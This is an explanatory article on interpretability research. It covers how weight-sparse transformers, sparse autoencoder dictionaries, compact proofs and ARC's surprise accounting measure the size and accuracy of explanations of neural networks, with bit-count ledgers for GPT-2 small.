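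The quotation-mark circuit has 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the right token and copies the second's to the end of the string. These components have 41 edges in all, so the circuit omits most of their connections. For a task about nested lists, six channels have 283 edges. Gao and colleagues found that the nested-list circuit averages a count of open brackets over the preceding text, and correctly predicted that a very long list would cause the model to make a mistake. Such lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

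*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role, which isn't true of dense models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed total number of weights, including zeros, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

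That is the closest thing to a measurement of the overhead of avoiding superposition, but it's rough. Some of the overhead comes from neurons that die during training and from hardware that isn't built for sparse matrices. The models also still have some superposition, since in the harder tasks a concept is often spread over several neurons that have other functions too.

A sparse network can take little storage. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 11.4 bits for its position and 16 for its value. A network with 10 billion weights, of which 10 million are nonzero, therefore takes about as much storage as a dense network with 17 million weights. If compute rises in proportion to the total number of weights, zeros included, a model this sparse that takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to run as a dense one would have between a tenth as many nonzero weights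 as the dense model and the same number. This is a guess from round figures that may not describe the same models, but it suggests that removing superposition could require a much wider network but not many more bits.

### Connecting a sparse network to a dense one

An explanation of a sparse network trained from scratch applies only to that network. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP sublayer. They trained the sparse models and bridges to translate accurately in both directions and to reproduce the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, which switch from one network to the other partway through.

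Gao and colleagues then changed one channel in a four-layer sparse model so that a double quotation mark looked like a single one, and translated the change into the activations of the four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change, meant to make a line starting with "return" look like one starting with "while", made the dense model more likely to end the line with a colon, but the effect was weaker. They call these results preliminary, and two edits are not enough to show that the networks compute everything in the same way.

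The bridges take up much of the storage that the sparse weights save. Each bridge is an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the full explanation of the dense model is a sparse network plus a dictionary for every sublayer. Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a frontier model completely this way, because the sparse counterpart would take too much compute to train. They suggest training one only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

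## What a fair comparison of sizes would count

Published sizes for dictionaries, weight components and sparse networks leave out different things. The message lengths for SAEs and for weight components omit the dictionary, and the weight counts for dictionaries omit the labels. A fair comparison of an explanation's size with its network's must describe the same object on both sides, use the same unit and the same accuracy, count every part, and state what the reader is assumed to know already.

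### Conditions for a fair comparison

One layer's SAE and a whole network's weights describe different things, so the ratio of their sizes means little. If the goal is to explain the network's behaviour on some text, both sizes should include that text, because someone with only the weights needs it as much as someone with only the SAE's dictionary.

Bits are the most convenient unit because numbers, words and choices from a list all convert into them. A fair comparison must also set precision by the same rule for the explanation and the network, such as using the fewest bits per number that keep the required accuracy. Rounding the dictionary from 16 bits per number to 8 while leaving the network at 16 halves the ratio of their sizes without improving the explanation.

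A fair comparison has to hold accuracy equal, because almost any description can be made shorter if it is allowed more errors. With no limit on error, an empty description would always be the shortest.

An explanation made of latents has directions, connections between latents, labels, and a remainder that the latents miss. Leaving one of these out means measuring a different and usually less useful explanation. But a part that can be derived from the others shouldn't add to the measured size.

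Labels rely on the reader's background knowledge as much as Greenblatt's manual did, which is easy to forget when comparing sizes. To score labels automatically, researchers give them to a language model that may be many times larger than the network under study. Using that model is legitimate if they declare it, but then whoever encodes the network's weights is also allowed to use it to look for a shorter code.

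### A ledger for GPT-2 small

The following figures are calculated for GPT-2 small, assuming 16 bits per number and 25,000 latents for each of the twelve layers. Every latent has a 20-word label at 10 bits a word, the rate Greenblatt assumed for his manual.

| What one counts | Bits | Compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | 2.0 billion | 1 |
| Twelve SAEs | 7.4 billion | 3.7 times |
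| Their decoders alone | 3.7 billion | 1.9 times |
| 300,000 labels | 60 million | 3 per cent |
| The weights and the twelve SAEs | 9.4 billion | 4.7 times |
| Twelve transcoders and the weights they don't replace | 8.5 billion | 4.3 times |
| Every connection between neighbouring dictionaries | 110 billion | 55 times |

The explanation is nearly four times as large as the network counting the SAEs, and about 3 per cent as large counting only the labels.

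Labels alone can't reproduce the network's behaviour. A label takes 200 bits, while the decoder direction it stands for takes 12,288, and nobody can recover from the label the exact direction, the latent's activation threshold, or its effect on later layers. Even a low error rate would matter if a reader used the labels to judge which latents are active on a token. If 100 of the 25,000 latents are active and the reader wrongly picks 1 per cent of the rest, the reader's picks will include about 249 inactive latents and at most 100 active ones. Such a reader could probably tell what a passage is about, but couldn't calculate the probabilities of the next token.

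The SAEs can't reproduce the network's behaviour on their own, because getting from one layer to the next still requires the network's weights. With those weights included, a working explanation of this kind takes 9.4 billion bits. Transcoders replace the MLPs, but they still need about 67 million of the network's weights for attention and the embeddings.

Adding the last row of the table to the total would count the same information twice. The row covers eleven pairs of neighbouring dictionaries, with 25,000 × 25,000 possible connections per pair. A reader who has the weights and the dictionaries can calculate all of these connections. With transcoders, the direct connection between two latents is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later one's encoder direction.

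A reader who wants to discard the weights does have to count the connections, but can leave out most of the directions, since a "decompiled" network needs them only at its input and output. If 100 incoming connections were enough for each latent, each connection would take 14.6 bits to identify its source and 16 for its strength, or about 840 million bits in all. That is less than half the size of the network, but the 100 is only an illustration. Including the bits that identify sources also makes it harder for the feature-level description to be the smaller one in Jenner's comparison. For one GPT-2 MLP, the break-even point falls from 189 connections per latent to about 99, because a dense matrix needs no extra bits to identify the source of each weight.

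### The error that dictionaries leave

Equal accuracy is the hardest condition to meet, because an SAE doesn't rebuild activations exactly. Researchers call what it misses dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to the share of variance that SAEs with W latents leave unexplained in layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active:

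unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

By this formula, 16,000 latents leave 31 per cent unexplained, a million leave 22 per cent, and ten million would leave 20 per cent. Adding more latents would never bring the figure below 18.6 per cent.

This floor is an extrapolation, and nobody has established its cause. One proposal is that activations contain some unstructured noise. Shi and colleagues cite a control experiment on pure noise, where the error fell with width at an exponent of −0.04, so halving it would take about 33 million times as many latents. On GPT-2 small's activations the exponent was about −0.26, so halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 14 times as many.

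Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the activation could predict between 15 and 72 per cent of the error vector's variance, averaged over coordinates, depending on the SAE. For GPT-2 small, such a map would add only 590,000 weights, or 1.5 per cent of the number in an SAE with 25,000 latents. But the map is dense, so it would improve the accuracy without giving a reader any separate parts to understand.

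In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the rest of the error stayed roughly the same size as the SAEs widened, for a given number of active latents. Wider SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. Both kinds of error raised the network's loss in proportion to their size, so one can't dismiss either as harmless.

A fair comparison could count the SAE's error, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, by sending it along with the SAE's code. The GPT-2 SAE discussed earlier captures 93 per cent of the variance. If the activations were normally distributed and the error were spread evenly, sending the error instead of the raw activations would save about 1,473 bits per token. The SAE's code takes up to 1,405 bits per token, so a message that restored full accuracy might be hardly any shorter than the raw activations.

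Other published figures for what an explanation misses have different denominators. Shi and colleagues list, among others, dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet that explain at least 65 per cent of the variance, and circuit diagrams for a later Claude model that gave their makers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neither of these figures can be converted into the other.

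Those measurements date from 2024 and 2025 and mostly concern ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff tested whether the explanation stays similar when the text is paraphrased. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. For GPT-2's SAEs, the two lists typically shared about 11 latents at an average layer, and fewer than five when a language model rewrote the whole sentence. GPT-2's transcoders changed less, sharing about 18 latents after the one-word change and 14 after the full rewrite. Some of this change may be correct, since GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed for 21 per cent of the one-word paraphrases.

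Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on the gap between an SAE's output and the real activation, over a region containing all the paraphrases of a sentence. The gap was larger in later layers. When they retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 to reduce the gap, the limit fell by about 90 per cent, and the average number of active latents fell by 81 per cent, to 13.9. Better training can therefore tighten the limit without a larger dictionary. But the limit applies to the worst coordinate of one layer's activations, and doesn't measure how much the network's loss rises.

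### How small a model would do as well

The usual score for accuracy, loss recovered, depends on a baseline:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with explanation − original loss) / (loss with part removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and substituting the explanation raises it to 3.3. If the baseline is setting the part's output to zero, which raises the loss to 9, the explanation recovers 95 per cent. If the baseline is replacing the output with its average, which raises the loss only to 5, the same explanation recovers 85 per cent. Researchers use both baselines, and the choice is unrelated to how good the explanation is.

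A more meaningful test would compare the explanation's length with the length of the smallest ordinary model that has the same loss. One would substitute the explanation for everything it is supposed to explain, all at once, and measure the loss on new text. One would then train ordinary models of several sizes on the same data and find the smallest that reaches this loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-2 small with twelve explained layers predicts text only as well as an ordinary model with 60 million parameters, which takes up 0.96 billion bits. The twelve SAEs are then 7.7 times as large as a model of equal accuracy. The ratio in the ledger was 3.7 because it did not include the lost accuracy.

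This addresses the old objection that a smaller model is also a shorter, less accurate description by measuring how much accuracy is lost. The measured loss depends on the text used, and an explanation could lose little accuracy on average but still fail on rare inputs that somebody cares about.

The figures for this are now measured instead of guessed, at least for small networks. Greenblatt's 2023 threshold for explanations of GPT-4 was a rough estimate, but in 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues compared the loss of VPD's short description with the loss at earlier stages of their model's own training. Their version of the test needs only saved copies from training, not extra models, but its result is in computing time instead of size.

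### Explanations as proofs

Counting the bits in an explanation doesn't measure how much work it takes to use it. In *compact proofs*, the length of an explanation is the amount of work needed to prove something about the network using that explanation.

Jason Gross, who had suggested in the exchange between Sharkey and Jenner that an explanation should be a formal proof, led the main study, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). He and his colleagues set out to prove statements of the form "this network's average accuracy is at least b". Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program, when run on the weights of any network with this architecture, never returns a number above the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one trained network, where it returns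 b. The general argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The proof's tightness is b divided by the true accuracy.

Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work but is useless. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a fairly tight bound with little work.

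Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights (calculated from its shape). Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. They all use much the same method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it, and copies what it attends to.

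This understanding shortens the proof in stages. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Separating the network into attention, copying and a direct path from input to output means the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the network is right on every such sequence built from an input's numbers with the same largest and last numbers, it is also right on that input. A still shorter proof uses the head's tendency to mostly ignore small numbers, treating them as a group and assuming the worst case for them.

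| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder treatment of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum of two quantities that share a variable. The cruder method finds the worst case of each quantity separately, even if the two worst cases need different values of the shared variable. The better method first moves the average of one quantity into the other, which leaves less to bound by its worst case. This helps here because some parts of the network vary much more with one variable than with another.

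Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. They took a proof to use more understanding if it left fewer free parameters to check by brute force, and shorter proofs generally left fewer. Some proofs treated the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number. These gave tighter bounds for networks in which that was closer to true, even when the proofs were equally long. An inaccurate explanation therefore gives a looser bound in this scheme.

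The scheme can give very loose bounds when it chains several approximations. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which has one dominant direction and some small leftovers. Gross and colleagues tried to save work by approximating each matrix separately. The leftovers hardly matter in the real network, but a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy useless. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

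Later work has tried to produce the proofs automatically. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose single set of latents describes several layers at once. Let e be the largest possible error in the reconstruction at one layer, and K the largest factor by which the next layer can stretch a difference. The error at the next layer is then at most

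K × e + t

where t is the error that arises when the reconstruction itself passes through the layer. If K were 2 everywhere, an error could grow about 4,000-fold over twelve layers.

Part of t comes from latents that interact. The proof would be short if one could analyse each latent alone, but several usually feed the same neuron. In standard crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest latent supplied on average only 30 per cent of the input a neuron received from latents. A training penalty raised this share to 80 per cent, while reconstruction error rose by about 20 per cent. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but none for a whole model. The reconstructions also got much worse with depth. Replacing activations with their reconstructions preserved more than 90 per cent of performance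 in the first layer and 13 per cent in the last, relative to removing the MLP's output.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, expects guarantees of this kind to be unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to drop the requirement of proof. Instead of allowing for every way in which errors could combine, one assumes that they are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Mathematicians reason like this when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. ARC calls such an argument a heuristic explanation, and measures its quality in bits:

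total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, or the number of times something in it "just worked out". The second measures how improbable the facts are to someone who accepts the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but here they have the same unit, so we can add them.

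ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations, and the task is to explain why.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in it | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
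| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate, which takes 1 bit, reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits, one for each pair of matching places in the two halves. It raises the probability of TRUE only to 78 per cent, so it saves barely more bits than it takes. The pattern of AND and OR gates takes 7 more bits. By De Morgan's laws, the patterns together mean that one half is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

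On this view, an explanation is complete when its total size is no larger than the amount of selection that went into the thing it explains. The circuit's builder chose one half at random and derived the other half from it, so any further pattern would be a coincidence. A lookup table can also be a complete explanation if the network has only memorised its answers.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, applies this to tiny trained networks. The smallest network discussed has 10 parameters. It finds the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. The explanation consists of checking the signs of the weights and the relative sizes of a few (14 bits), comparing coefficients in four regions of the input space (4 bits), and finding that two more pairs of coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). These steps total 40 bits and leave almost no surprise, while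 the weights take 160 bits at 16 bits each. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection in training.

ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Researchers identified what several of the larger network's 16 neurons compute, and built a better network by hand from the same idea. But they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the ones they had designed, or use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. Checking every region of the input space separately would work in principle, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon contain more bits than the weights.

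ARC has since moved to the related aim of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows the explanation to be about as large as the network, and as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read it. The algorithm has to answer many randomly chosen questions with the same explanation, because the explanation could otherwise just contain the answer.

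This approach has had some success with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, for random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its estimates sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needs. The method treats activations as normally distributed, then corrects for small deviations. Training can make other deviations important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. One idea is to use a compressed description of the weights as the advice. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the group did not yet fully understand how to turn structure into such advice in even one non-trivial case. Real text adds another difficulty, because nobody has a formula for its distribution.

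### The same dictionary under each measure

The twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small are 3.7 times as large as the network in bits, and larger still relative to an ordinary model of equal accuracy.

The size of a dictionary matters to a compact proof only through the computation it adds or saves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the method as a test for any mechanistic explanation, including one produced by another method. Running the SAEs on every token takes 230 million multiplications per token for the encoders alone, while the whole network takes about 124 million. A proof that did this would be longer than brute force and less tight. A dictionary could help only if the proof went through the latents instead of the tokens. Calculating every direct connection between neighbouring dictionaries takes about 5 trillion multiplications, while running the network on a billion tokens takes more than 20,000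 times as many. A large dictionary could therefore make a proof much shorter, if somebody can control the interactions and errors that the connections leave out.

Surprise accounting is stricter. ARC hasn't published such an account for a large dictionary, but it gives an autoencoder's parameters as an example of an explanation's free parameters. It also treats the size of a network's weights in bits as an upper limit on the selection that went into the network. For GPT-2 small, that limit is 2.0 billion bits. If all their parameters are free and take 16 bits each, SAEs with more than about 6,700 latents per layer exceed the limit even before counting any remaining surprise. They could stay within it only if most of those parameters followed from a shorter rule.

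The training script is such a rule in one sense, since it can regenerate the whole dictionary from the network, the text and a seed. The researcher at ARC discusses a similar case, the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned without any training data. A short program and a random seed determine all of its weights, but producing them takes an enormous amount of computing. He suggests that a useful description might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. The script that trains a dictionary would come near the beginning of such a series, and the written-out table of directions near the end. A comparison with the network would therefore also have to specify how long the reader may compute.
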